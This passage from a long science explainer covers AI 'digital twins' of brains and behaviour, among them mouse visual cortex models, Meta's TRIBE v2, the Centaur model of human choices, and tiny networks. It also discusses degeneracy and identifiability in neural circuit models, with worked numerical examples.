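The twins also predicted responses to kinds of images they had not been trained on, such as drifting stripes, flashing dots and moving noise. In another three mice, Wang and colleagues compared each neuron's preferred line angle with its twin's. The median difference was 4° for the most strongly tuned 11% of neurons and 7° for a broader group of 43%. The remaining neurons responded more evenly to different angles, so their preferences are harder to determine.

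One of the twins represents the mouse whose cubic millimetre of cortex researchers later sliced and mapped. Researchers can still show the twin new videos, although the mouse is dead. The model had received no information about anatomy, but a neuron's 512 weights predicted which of four visual areas it came from with 68% accuracy (25% by guessing) and which of 11 cell types it belonged to with 32% accuracy (9% by guessing).

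### Looking inside the twin

Researchers usually investigate a twin by searching for what excites each neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening more than a million images per neuron, far more than anyone could show a living mouse. A program can also start with an image and gradually change it until the model neuron responds as strongly as possible. Researchers can then show the most effective images to a real animal, and in several earlier studies the real neurons responded as predicted. *Dual-feature selectivity* bases its own conclusions mainly on simulated responses and lists this as its most important limitation.

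This check is necessary because a twin can have its own quirks. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that the mouse twin tends to assign neurons to locations closer to the middle of the screen than standard measurements do. The model's design may cause this shift, or the twin may be right and the standard method, which makes simpler assumptions, wrong.

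Even when the images work, they show only what a neuron responds to, not how the brain produces the response. The mouse twin's core is a general-purpose video-processing network whose units don't represent individual cells, unlike those in Lappalainen's fly model. The twin is therefore a simulation of the visual cortex, not an emulation.

### Human twins and what brain imaging averages over

Researchers cannot image single neurons across a healthy person's brain, so most human models use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen and blood flow. A scan divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and records one value per voxel every second or so. The mapped sample of human cortex had about 16,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre, so at that density a voxel two millimetres across would average over about 130,000 neurons. If half of them fire faster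 and the other half slower, the scan may show no change. fMRI also blurs timing, because blood flow peaks several seconds after the neurons fire, whereas a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second.

In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts fMRI responses to films, speech and text. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that Meta trained it on more than 1,000 hours of scans, and The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* puts the number of people at 720. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model a digital twin of human neural activity.

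The Goan reports a correlation of about 0.4 between TRIBE's predictions and a group's average response on the cleanest data. For people outside its training data, TRIBE predicted the group's average better than most members' own scans did, because one person's scan is noisy and differs from everyone else's in many small ways. TRIBE also reproduced some classic experiments, locating the regions that respond most to faces, places and written words. These results show that TRIBE can locate known brain regions, but not that it can find unknown ones. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, TRIBE's developers caution that its predictions still need experimental tests.

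The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026, aims to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years and train a foundation model on the recordings (The Transmitter, *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain*, 2026). That is about 140 hours per person, compared with about an hour and a half in Meta's data. The project will use 7-tesla fMRI and magnetoencephalography, which detects the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Magnetoencephalography can follow changes within milliseconds, but each sensor picks up the combined signal of a great many neurons. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are supporting the project, with more money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

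Recording each person for 140 hours should reduce the noise and reveal individual differences that Meta's model can't learn. It won't separate the neurons within a voxel, however, because each measurement still averages over them. If a few thousand scattered neurons encode a kinship index, a model trained on these data could predict a person's responses to photographs of siblings without representing the index.

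Some researchers would not call any of these models twins yet. Ruohan Zhang, who led a 2026 review covered in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, reserves the term for a model that represents one living person and keeps changing as new measurements arrive. That definition excludes a model of the average response and a model of a dead mouse.

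Another approach starts with components that have a biological meaning. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports that researchers fitted models to scans of 6,986 people at rest. Each model had 90 connected regions containing populations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the researchers adjusted its settings until the simulated scan resembled the person's own. Personalised models matched the scans 12% better on average than group models. The excitability settings also correlated with grey matter volume, which the fitting had not used, but the average correlation was only 0.266. These settings are easier to interpret than a mouse neuron's 512 weights, but different settings might reproduce the same scan. *Virtual brain models* adds that models of this general kind can reproduce large-scale activity patterns without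 reproducing the brain's computations. They can't learn, and they have no senses or body.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Psychologists can fit a model to behaviour without using brain recordings. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 160 psychology experiments and rewrote them as text, including the instructions, each choice a participant made and what happened next. The collection, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Many of the experiments are "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options, like slot machines, and learn which pays best.

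They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur. They kept Llama's original weights fixed and added about 100 million new ones, 0.15% of the original number. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted the participants' choices, not the rest of the text.

Each prediction's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better, and assigning equal probability to two options scores 0.69. The table compares Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with models that psychologists designed for the particular task.

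| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means it typically gave about 64% probability to the choice the person made, while the psychologists' models gave about 57%. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments on which Binz and colleagues compared the models.

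The comparison gives Centaur an advantage because the psychologists' models had to use the same settings for everyone, including how fast people learn, although researchers often fit these separately to each person. Centaur's input includes all of a participant's earlier choices, so its later predictions can adjust to someone who learns slowly. On the three-option task, the psychologists' model also had to use settings from a two-option task, and it did only slightly better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

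Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on some tasks by feeding its own choices back into the model. In one bandit task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, it reproduced the mixture of learning strategies found across participants. In economic games, it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time but an artificial player only 35% of the time, and human participants had shown a similar pattern.

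To test whether extra training had made Centaur more like the brain, researchers compared its internal activity with Llama's. Centaur's activity better predicted fMRI scans of 94 people doing a choice task. But the researchers averaged the fMRI signal within each of about 100 regions of cortex. The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, so each region would contain about 200 million. In five people who read sentences in a scanner, the extra training improved the correlation by only 0.007, which was barely significant.

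### Does Centaur model the mind?

Critics accept that Centaur predicts well, but dispute that this makes it a model of cognition. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), tested it on tasks where human limits are well known. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, while Centaur could recall 256. It also produced reaction times of a millisecond, which are impossible for a person. A theory of memory has to explain why people can recall only about seven digits, and Centaur seems to have no such limit.

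In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task instructions or replaced them with an order to give the same answer every time. Centaur did worse, but still often predicted the human choices better than the psychologists' models did. A person told to keep pressing one key would press it. Centaur may therefore rely more on patterns in the earlier choices, such as people's tendency to repeat themselves, than on understanding the task.

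Sabrina Namazova and colleagues, in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), tested whether Centaur could stand in for human participants. They found that Centaur predicted people's next choices well, but that the behaviour it generated by itself differed systematically from theirs. This conflicts with the more encouraging results from the few tasks that Binz and colleagues simulated. The finding matters because a model that predicts one choice at a time gets the person's real history at every step, which can hide errors that would otherwise build up.

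Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step, and their paper includes an example of how Centaur might help. Participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They wrote this rule as a formula, and it fitted the choices better than the three rules in the original study. But Centaur fitted them much better still, so the rule missed some predictable behaviour.

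They therefore looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In these, people had chosen a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the two least reliable experts like product B. The tie-break rule always picks B. The researchers replaced it with a weighted average of two scores. The first counts every expert equally, so A gets 1 and B gets 2. The second gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.375. If the second score has 70% of the weight, A's total is 1 and B's is about 0.86, so the formula predicts that the person picks A. This formula is easy to understand and fitted the data about as well as Centaur did.

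Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine two simple rules rather than weighing all the ratings. But averaging the two scores in this way gives the same result as a single rule that weights the experts at 1, 0.65, 0.475 and about 0.39. The original study had tested a rule of that kind, but only with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Centaur helped the researchers find a better formula, but the formula doesn't show whether people use two rules or one.

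### Very small networks and short programs

Two other projects, both published in 2025, aimed for readable models from the start. Their subject was reward learning, for which psychologists already have a standard rule. After each choice, a person updates the value of the chosen option:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The reward is 1 if the option pays and 0 if it doesn't. The learning rate, α, determines how far each result moves the value. Another formula turns the difference between the options' values into a probability of choosing each one:

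probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

A larger β makes the person more likely to choose the option with the higher value.

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar replaced the standard rule with recurrent neural networks of one to four units. A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself, so it can remember earlier trials. The researchers trained the networks to predict the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. The networks often predicted choices better than the standard models did, and about as well as much larger networks.

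The network has so few units that researchers can plot everything it stores, with the current preference on the horizontal axis and the change after the next result on the vertical axis. The standard rule gives a straight line for each result because its learning rate, α, is constant. Some of the trained networks gave curves instead, which means that a subject's learning rate varied with their current preference.

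For example, suppose that options A and B both start with a value of 0.5, that β is 4, and that a person chooses A twice. The first choice is rewarded but the second is not. Under the standard rule, α is always 0.3. Under the alternative, α is 0.3 while the value of A is below 0.6 and 0.1 above that. These numbers are made up, but the small networks showed this kind of change in α.

| | Standard rule | Changing learning rate |
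|---|---|---|
| Value of A at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After A pays | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| After A doesn't pay | 0.455 | 0.585 |
| Probability of choosing A next | 46% | 58% |

The standard rule predicts that the person will probably switch to B, while the altered rule predicts that they will probably stay with A. One choice would be weak evidence, but thousands could show which rule fits better.

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues searched for rules, written as computer programs, that predict choices. A language model writes a short program, and a second program fits the first one's settings to the data and scores it. The language model is then prompted to improve on some of the best programs so far, and the cycle repeats many times. The researchers applied this method to reward learning in humans, rats and fruit flies.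 For each species, the best programs predicted choices better than the best models designed by scientists.

In such a program, the changing learning rate above would be one line of code that uses 0.3 if the value is below 0.6 and 0.1 otherwise. In a small network, it would be a bend in a graph, which a researcher would have to interpret. The program is easier to read, but the language model that writes it has learned from many psychology textbooks and may keep producing variations on ideas that psychologists already have. A small network does not have this bias. The number of units it needs also roughly indicates how many separate quantities a person must keep track of, which is harder to judge from a program.

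These models are more exact than the sibling map because they specify how each value changes after each result. But they depend on many choices by the same individual. Slot machine experiments can collect a thousand choices from one person in an afternoon, whereas the experience of growing up with a sibling can't be repeated to collect more data.

### Does predicting a brain explain it?

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bingni Brunton, of the University of Washington, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes the dispute over whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body. The answers have practical consequences because several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars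 on such models.

The best case for the models starts with their ability to work on new brains. The mouse core needed only a short recording from each new animal, so different mice must process images in similar ways. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* compares this to language, arguing that neural activity must also have shared "characters" and "grammatical rules". If so, a model that has learned them contains information scientists want, and it is much easier to examine than a brain. Researchers can record every unit, remove any part and repeat an experiment a million times. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, recommends treating AI models much as biologists treat laboratory animals, altering them to see what changes. Like a laboratory animal, a model can be useful for research without itself being a theory.

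A predictive model can also show how much a theory is missing. Without Centaur, the tie-break rule would have looked like a success, because it beat all its earlier rivals.

Sceptics answer that scientists don't understand the models either. "You can't explain one black box with another black box", the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). This objection is weaker than it sounds, since researchers can examine how a model works internally and have already learned something from small models. A greater danger is that they will find a mechanism that the brain doesn't have.

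Two results from 2026 suggest that this danger is real. Researchers at York University in Canada tested AI models that predict neurons' responses to images, then used those responses to predict the models' internal features. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) reports that the models predicted the responses well, but the responses predicted many of the models' features poorly. Some of those features may exist in neurons that nobody recorded. But others probably belong only to the models, and studying them would mislead someone trying to learn about vision.

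The other result is Brunton's own. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), she and her colleagues connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and the combination has no biological meaning. The translating network must have learned to make up for the wrong brain. The Carboncopies Foundation had worried about this in Eon's virtual fly, and the experiment shows that the worry was justified. Brunton and her colleagues still think virtual animals can be useful if biology supports both their parts and the connections between them.

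The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* also argues that a good explanation is short enough to reuse in another subject. Psychologists first used drift-diffusion models, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, to explain people's decisions. The same models later explained why some single neurons gradually fire faster before a decision. Researchers would not have got this idea from a network that had only memorised inputs and outputs. Keyon Vafa and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a network that they trained to predict planets' orbits. It did so accurately, but when they adapted it to predict forces, they found that it had not learned Newton's law of gravity.

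Whether an explanation must include the body probably depends on what is being explained. Removing the information about running and pupil width made the mouse twin only 2.8% less accurate, and removing eye position made it 2.3% less accurate. This suggests that researchers can describe a good deal of early vision without modeling the body in detail. However, the mice were watching a film they couldn't change. A mouse in a field decides what it will see next by moving, and a model trained on passive viewing can't show how that works.

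The sceptics are right that accurate prediction is not enough, but the Centaur example shows that it can help. The most useful test would be to intervene in the brain. Shiu's fly model passed most tests of this kind. The mouse twin can't predict the effects of such interventions, because its neurons are only outputs of the core and don't influence one another, so silencing one in the model would leave the others unchanged.

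## What limits the precision of these models

Some limits on these models come from equipment. Nobody can yet record every neuron in a brain, for example, but microscopes and electrodes keep improving. Other limits would remain even with a perfect record of everything an animal sensed and did, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Better instruments help reduce these limits only if researchers also choose the right thing to measure or disturb.

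### What nobody can record yet

To check a brain model fully, researchers would need to record every spike from every neuron. Current methods lack either coverage or speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrode probes can follow several thousand neurons at once. Voltage imaging, which makes cells change brightness with their voltage, can detect single spikes in tens of thousands. Calcium imaging covers nearly all of a larval zebrafish's brain, or about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, which is about 1.4% of the neurons in its brain. But it detects the calcium that enters a neuron when it fires, and calcium levels change too slowly to separate spikes that come close together.

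Neuromodulators and neuropeptides are even harder to track, and existing recordings of them are sparse. Wiring maps also show very little about a synapse's receptors or a neuron's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane. Receptors and ion channels largely determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. These missing properties make up a model's unmeasured physiology.

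Better instruments could remove all these limits. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity, counting both the number of neurons and the recording speed, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. But they expect researchers to have wiring diagrams of large brains long before anyone can record most of the cells in them.

### Rating a digital twin by its data

Ruohan Zhang's 2026 review also proposed judging a digital twin by the measurements behind it instead of by its number of neurons. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* calls this the "measurement-defined emulation scale". The scale is based on how fine the measurements are, how much of the brain they cover and whether researchers can update them as the brain changes. The mouse twins do well on fineness because they predict individual cells, but they cover a small part of the brain, and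 researchers can't take new measurements from a dead mouse. A model fitted to repeated fMRI scans of one person would be less fine, but it would cover more of the brain and could be updated with new scans.

Zhang and colleagues expect digital twins of human brains to combine electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI scans of the person's whole brain. Only the scans would come from that person's own living brain, so the finest details would be estimates based on other people's brains.

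The scale is a useful check on announcements about size. The Brighter Side of News describes a 2024 platform that used MRI data to simulate up to 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion synapses. The review still classes current systems as partial counterparts, because they reproduce some of a brain's structure or activity without continuing to track that brain. A 2025 system came closer. It took in electrical recordings from macaques in real time, updated its estimate of the brain's state, and distinguished waking from anaesthesia. But even a high rating would show only that a twin had good data, which can still fit more than one mechanism.

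### Different settings, same output

Suppose that an input neuron drives a middle neuron, which drives an output neuron, and that each connection multiplies the signal by its strength:

middle = a × input

output = b × middle = a × b × input

A researcher who can observe only the input and output finds that the output is always six times the input. The two strengths could then be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair whose product is 6.

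| | Strengths 2 and 3 | Strengths 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output when the input is 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Output when the input is 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Middle neuron when the input is 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output when the input is 1 and the researcher adds 1 to the middle neuron | 9 | 12 |

The two circuits give the same output for every input, so testing more inputs cannot distinguish them. They can be distinguished by recording the middle neuron or by disturbing it by a known amount. The disturbance works because the change in output reveals b, and dividing 6 by b gives a.

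This chain shows degeneracy, meaning that different internal settings can produce the same behaviour. A related concept is identifiability, which is whether the available data could single out one model among those that fit. The strengths in the chain are not identifiable from input and output alone, but they become identifiable once the researcher has access to the middle of the chain.

Thresholds sometimes make a circuit easier to identify. If the researcher knew that the middle neuron passes nothing on until its value reaches 4, they could raise the input until an output appeared. The output would appear at an input of 2 if the first strength were 2, and at an input of 4 if it were 1. But the researcher rarely knows the threshold either, and doubling both the threshold and the first strength while halving the second would again leave the output unchanged.

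Psychologists have the same difficulty with the kinship index, which is supposed to lie between the cues and the willingness to help. They can observe the cues and the willingness, but they can't yet record or disturb the index itself.

### A lobster's rhythm, twenty million ways

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied degeneracy on a much larger scale. They modelled a small circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm in the stomach of crabs and lobsters. In this rhythm, three kinds of neuron repeatedly fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. The model had one cell of each kind and seven synapses between them. Prinz and colleagues used five versions of two of the cells and six versions of the third, each with a different mixture of ion channels. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths and the other three six, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to practically fix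 the receiving cell's voltage. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴, or 20,250,000, combinations.

About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a much stricter test. They used recordings from 99 lobsters to calculate the normal range of 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. All 15 were within the normal range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and most synapses could take any strength tested. Two of the circuits produced very similar rhythms even though every synapse and ion channel the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three.

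The rhythm did limit some properties of the circuit. One synapse was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of how easily current flows) in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and the same synapse is weak in real animals. The speed of the rhythm also depended largely on which version of the pacemaker cell the circuit contained. So researchers can infer a few properties of a circuit quite well from its output, but almost nothing about the others.

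Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations shows that real circuits vary so much. It can show only which circuits would work, and animals might use a narrow selection of them. Prinz and colleagues do cite some direct evidence of variation, from measurements in which the same identified neuron had several times as many of some ion channels in one animal as in another. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) describes further work indicating that neurons adjust their channels and synapses to maintain a target level of activity.

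The identifiability problem doesn't depend on who is right about this. Even if all lobsters had the same settings, a researcher could not work them out from the rhythm alone. Prinz and colleagues suggest narrowing the possibilities by requiring a model to behave correctly under several neuromodulators, because each one changes the circuit differently.

### Recording a few neurons in a known network

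Knowing how neurons are connected rules out many possible models, but not all. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) write that spiking models remain underconstrained even with the best available data on connections.

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of the models that remain consistent with both a connectome and a task. It uses two artificial networks. A "teacher" stands for the brain, and a "student" has the same wiring but different properties for its neurons and synapses. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar train the student to reproduce what the teacher does. Often the student learns the task while its neurons behave differently from the teacher's, so a connectome and a task together don't determine the activity.

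Recordings from a small, well-chosen set of the teacher's neurons can be enough to make the student's other neurons match the teacher's. In the three-neuron chain, recording one middle neuron was enough to determine both connection strengths. Something similar can happen in a large network, because each recorded neuron carries information about all the neurons that influence it. Researchers might therefore not need to wait for a method that records every neuron.

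The teacher is easier to model than a real brain because the student can become a copy of it. A real brain has mechanisms that the student lacks, such as neuromodulators, and a student trained on a few real neurons could match their activity by adjusting the wrong properties. To detect this error, researchers would have to test whether the student predicts the activity of neurons left out of its training.

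A correct model of a brain might still fail to predict what the brain will do next. *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction* (2024) makes this distinction in its title. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences grow until they dominate. Suppose that errors in a brain model doubled every 50 milliseconds. An error of one part in a thousand would be as large as the signal after about half a second, and measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only another half-second. Nobody knows how much of the brain's activity behaves like this. Where it does, a model could still predict averages, such as how often a person helps a sibling, even if not the next spike.

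### Does the real wiring matter?

The fly researchers' shuffled and rewired maps are examples of null wirings. If a model works with the real wiring but not with a null, researchers usually conclude that the wiring matters. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, a preprint from November, shows that this conclusion can depend on how the modeller chose the unmeasured physiology. Liu compares three procedures:

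- **Shared tuning.** The modeller adjusts the settings until the real wiring works, then runs the null with the same settings. Liu describes this as current practice.
- **Separate tuning.** The modeller finds the best settings for each wiring and compares the results.
- **Separate tuning within the data.** The modeller does the same, but only with settings that agree with independent measurements from the animal.

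Shared tuning can make the real wiring look better even when the wiring makes no difference. In this made-up example, four settings give each wiring two good scores and two bad ones.

| Setting | Real wiring | Null wiring |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both wirings average 0.7 and have a best score of 0.9. But a modeller who keeps only the settings where the real wiring scores at least 0.8 will keep A and B. In those two settings, the real wiring averages 0.9 and the null wiring 0.7.

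Liu derives the size of this bias for scores that follow a bell curve:

bias = σ × (1 − ρ) × λ

Here σ is how widely the scores vary, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ grows as the modeller becomes more selective. If σ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, keeping the best half of the settings creates a false advantage of about 0.04, and keeping the best tenth creates one of about 0.09. Liu checked this with placebos, comparing two shuffled wirings with one labelled "real". Under shared tuning, the wiring labelled "real" scored higher in all six kinds of comparison, by about 0.016 in a memory circuit and by up to 0.18 in a circuit for direction.

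### A result that reverses

The memory circuit was the fly's mushroom body, whose 5,177 main neurons are the Kenyon cells. Reward and punishment release dopamine there, which weakens the synapses of the cells that were active. Liu's model used the measured wiring and learned 60 odours in sequence. Its score was the share of odours it still classified correctly at the end. Seven settings were unknown, so Liu ran the model with 200 combinations of them. One null model shuffled the Kenyon cells' outputs, giving each cell another's connections.

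The table gives the advantage of the real wiring for this claim and three others. Scores for odour memory and direction memory use different scales.

| Wiring under test | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Separate tuning within the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the Kenyon cells | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Head direction, whole circuit | +0.72 | about +0.61 | No data to apply |
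| Head direction, inhibitory outputs only | +0.42 | +0.13 | No data to apply |

The reversal was caused by one unknown setting, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. This subtype is one of three and makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. With the real wiring, the model learned worse when α′β′ cells made up more of the active cells. Shuffling mixed the subtypes' outputs together, so the share no longer mattered. The real wiring therefore did better than the shuffled wiring when the share was low and worse when it was high. Only 26 of the 105 combinations with a share above 17.7% let the real-wiring model learn well enough to pass, so a modeller who tunes until the model works will mostly end up with a low share.

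Experiments suggest that α′β′ cells make up a high share of active cells. They are reportedly the easiest to excite, and Liu used this evidence to restrict the settings. In later imaging, a typical odour activated about 10% of the 1,771 αβ cells, 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells and 7% of the 2,489 γ cells. That is roughly 177, 275 and 174 cells, so α′β′ cells make up about 44% of the active cells.

When Liu ran the model with shares around that value, it learned with the real wiring in only 1 of 120 combinations, while the shuffled version learned in 34%. Flies do learn odours with the real wiring, so the model must be missing something, perhaps the way a large inhibitory neuron treats the different subtypes. Liu draws the same conclusion, which gives researchers a specific fault to repair.

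This is one researcher's preprint, and the negative result depends on few cases. Liu repeated the analysis with new settings and got the same reversal (+0.12 and −0.07), but only 11 of the new combinations both learned well and had a high enough α′β′ share. The warning about excitability has stronger support. In a version where all Kenyon cells were equally excitable, α′β′ cells made up only 2–8% of the active cells, and the real wiring did better under every procedure. Several whole-brain fly models give all neurons the same properties, so they may favour the real wiring in the mushroom body even if no one tuned them to.

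### A result that survives

The fly's head-direction circuit works like a compass. Its neurons form a ring, and a bump of activity on the ring marks the direction the fly is facing. The bump stays there in the dark, so the circuit must maintain it without visual input. Liu modelled 155 of the neurons with 400 combinations of settings. The real wiring held a bump in 42% of them, and a fully rewired circuit never did. Shuffling only the inhibitory neurons' outputs reduced the figure to 5%.

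Shared tuning exaggerated these advantages, in one case from 0.13 to 0.42, but the real wiring still performed better under separate tuning. A null model could match it if each neuron had its own adjustable setting. Liu notes that when other researchers trained such networks on shuffled compass wiring, the networks held a heading, but their activity no longer formed a proper ring. The evidence therefore supports the claim that this wiring makes a stable compass much easier to obtain, but not that no other wiring could produce one.

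Liu also tested a mirrored connectome in the visual model that Lappalainen and colleagues had trained. Rotating the model's wiring by 180° should do little harm, because the circuit then computes the same motion rotated, and a new readout that rotated it back would leave the error only about 0.07 above the original. Yet under shared tuning, the mirrored version had an error of 7.01, compared with 5.74 for a version whose connections Liu had scrambled and 5.25 for the real wiring. Retraining for 20,000 steps narrowed the gap but left the order unchanged. A null can therefore perform poorly because the settings suit another wiring, even when its own wiring is nearly as good.

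The type of null model also matters. According to *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), the number and strength of connections govern the overall response in a larval fly's network, while the exact wiring governs how it routes inputs. A null model that preserves only the numbers and strengths would probably reproduce the overall response but not the routing.

### Fifty models of one circuit

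In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) silenced parts of all 50 versions of the visual model to find out how they work. Any mechanism that the wiring determines should appear in every version.

Dhawan first searched each of the 50 versions of the model for a small set of cell types that was enough to make T4 and T5, the motion-detecting cells, respond to the right directions. The search succeeded in 25 versions. Dhawan then silenced the output of T4 and T5. After that, 40 versions could handle at most two of eight test clips. The other ten did better, so they must have been getting some information about motion by another route. A researcher who had studied only one version could have concluded either that the model relies entirely on T4 and T5 for information about motion or that it doesn't.

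The results also depended on what counted as success. In six versions, Dhawan retested the smallest set of cell types that had passed, with the added requirement that the cells respond with about normal strength, and only two of the six sets still passed. The method of removing a connection affected the results too. Dhawan ranked connections by a fast estimate of their importance and by the effect of actually replacing each connection's signal with an average. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.87 when the estimate assumed the same replacement, but only 0.13 when it assumed that the signal dropped to zero.

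Illusions were a further test, because a model with the fly's mechanism should make the fly's mistakes. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern whose brightness rises gradually and then drops sharply. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the versions would detect motion in the same direction as the fly, whichever way the pattern faced, but none did. In another illusion, moving stripes that keep switching between light and dark seem to go backwards. Many versions reproduced this at some speeds, but so did ordinary image-processing networks with no fly wiring, so reproducing it can't be evidence for the wiring.

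The model still made correct predictions about real cells, but these failures show that averaging over its versions, or picking the best one, can hide differences in how the circuit works from one version to another. Recordings or interventions in real flies could show which versions to keep.

### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Researchers who analyse a brain can't check their conclusions against a known answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulated chip that engineers already understood, from the single transistor to the overall flow of information. The chip was a processor used in early home computers, and the behaviours they studied were three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*. They could record every transistor and disable any of them, so measurement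 did not limit their analysis.

Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and found that some were necessary for one game but not for the others. A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs does some basic job that the game happens to use, though a neuroscientist might mistake it for a part dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. Other transistors changed their activity with the brightness of the picture, much as neurons in a visual area do, although their job was not to represent brightness. Jonas and Kording also tried methods that reduce many recordings to a few shared patterns. These methods revealed structure in the data, but not the hierarchy of logic gates, registers and instructions that an engineer would use to explain the chip. Jonas and Kording concluded that many approaches in neuroscience, when used naively, fall short of meaningful understanding.

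In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, a post on the forum of the brain-theory company Numenta, Subutai replied that this had long been obvious to people there, though it was good that someone had tried the experiment. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that an engineer could explain the chip by describing each module and then how the modules are wired together. Nobody knows what the modules of a brain are, or whether its organisation has a similar hierarchy, so the methods might work better or worse on a brain than on a chip.

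A chip is in some ways an unusually hard case, because its transistors are nearly all alike, whereas neurons come in thousands of types whose shapes and chemistry give clues to what they do. Fly researchers have used such clues, along with the wiring and interventions on single cell types, to make correct predictions. But the mistake about *Donkey Kong* is an error of reasoning that can be made about brains too. One example is the case of the patients who could reason about safety rules but not about cheating. Their injuries show that some of the damaged tissue was needed for reasoning about cheating and not for reasoning about safety rules, but this doesn't establish that the tissue's function is to detect cheats. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the task analysis and the experiments on healthy people.

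### Differences between individuals and errors in the map

Researchers who find a difference between two connectomes have to decide whether the animals differ or one of the maps is wrong. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) compared nine maps of the head-direction circuit. Four came from different flies, and the other five were alternative maps of those same flies, each made by changing one step of the reconstruction process. The distance in the table is roughly the share of connection strength that would have to move to turn one map into the other.

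| What changed | Distance |
|---|---|
| Filtering of weak connections, same fly | 0.022–0.038 |
| Software for detecting synapses, same fly | 0.084–0.090 |
| Proofreading, same fly | 0.000 in one fly, 0.104 in another |
| The fly | 0.108–0.212 |

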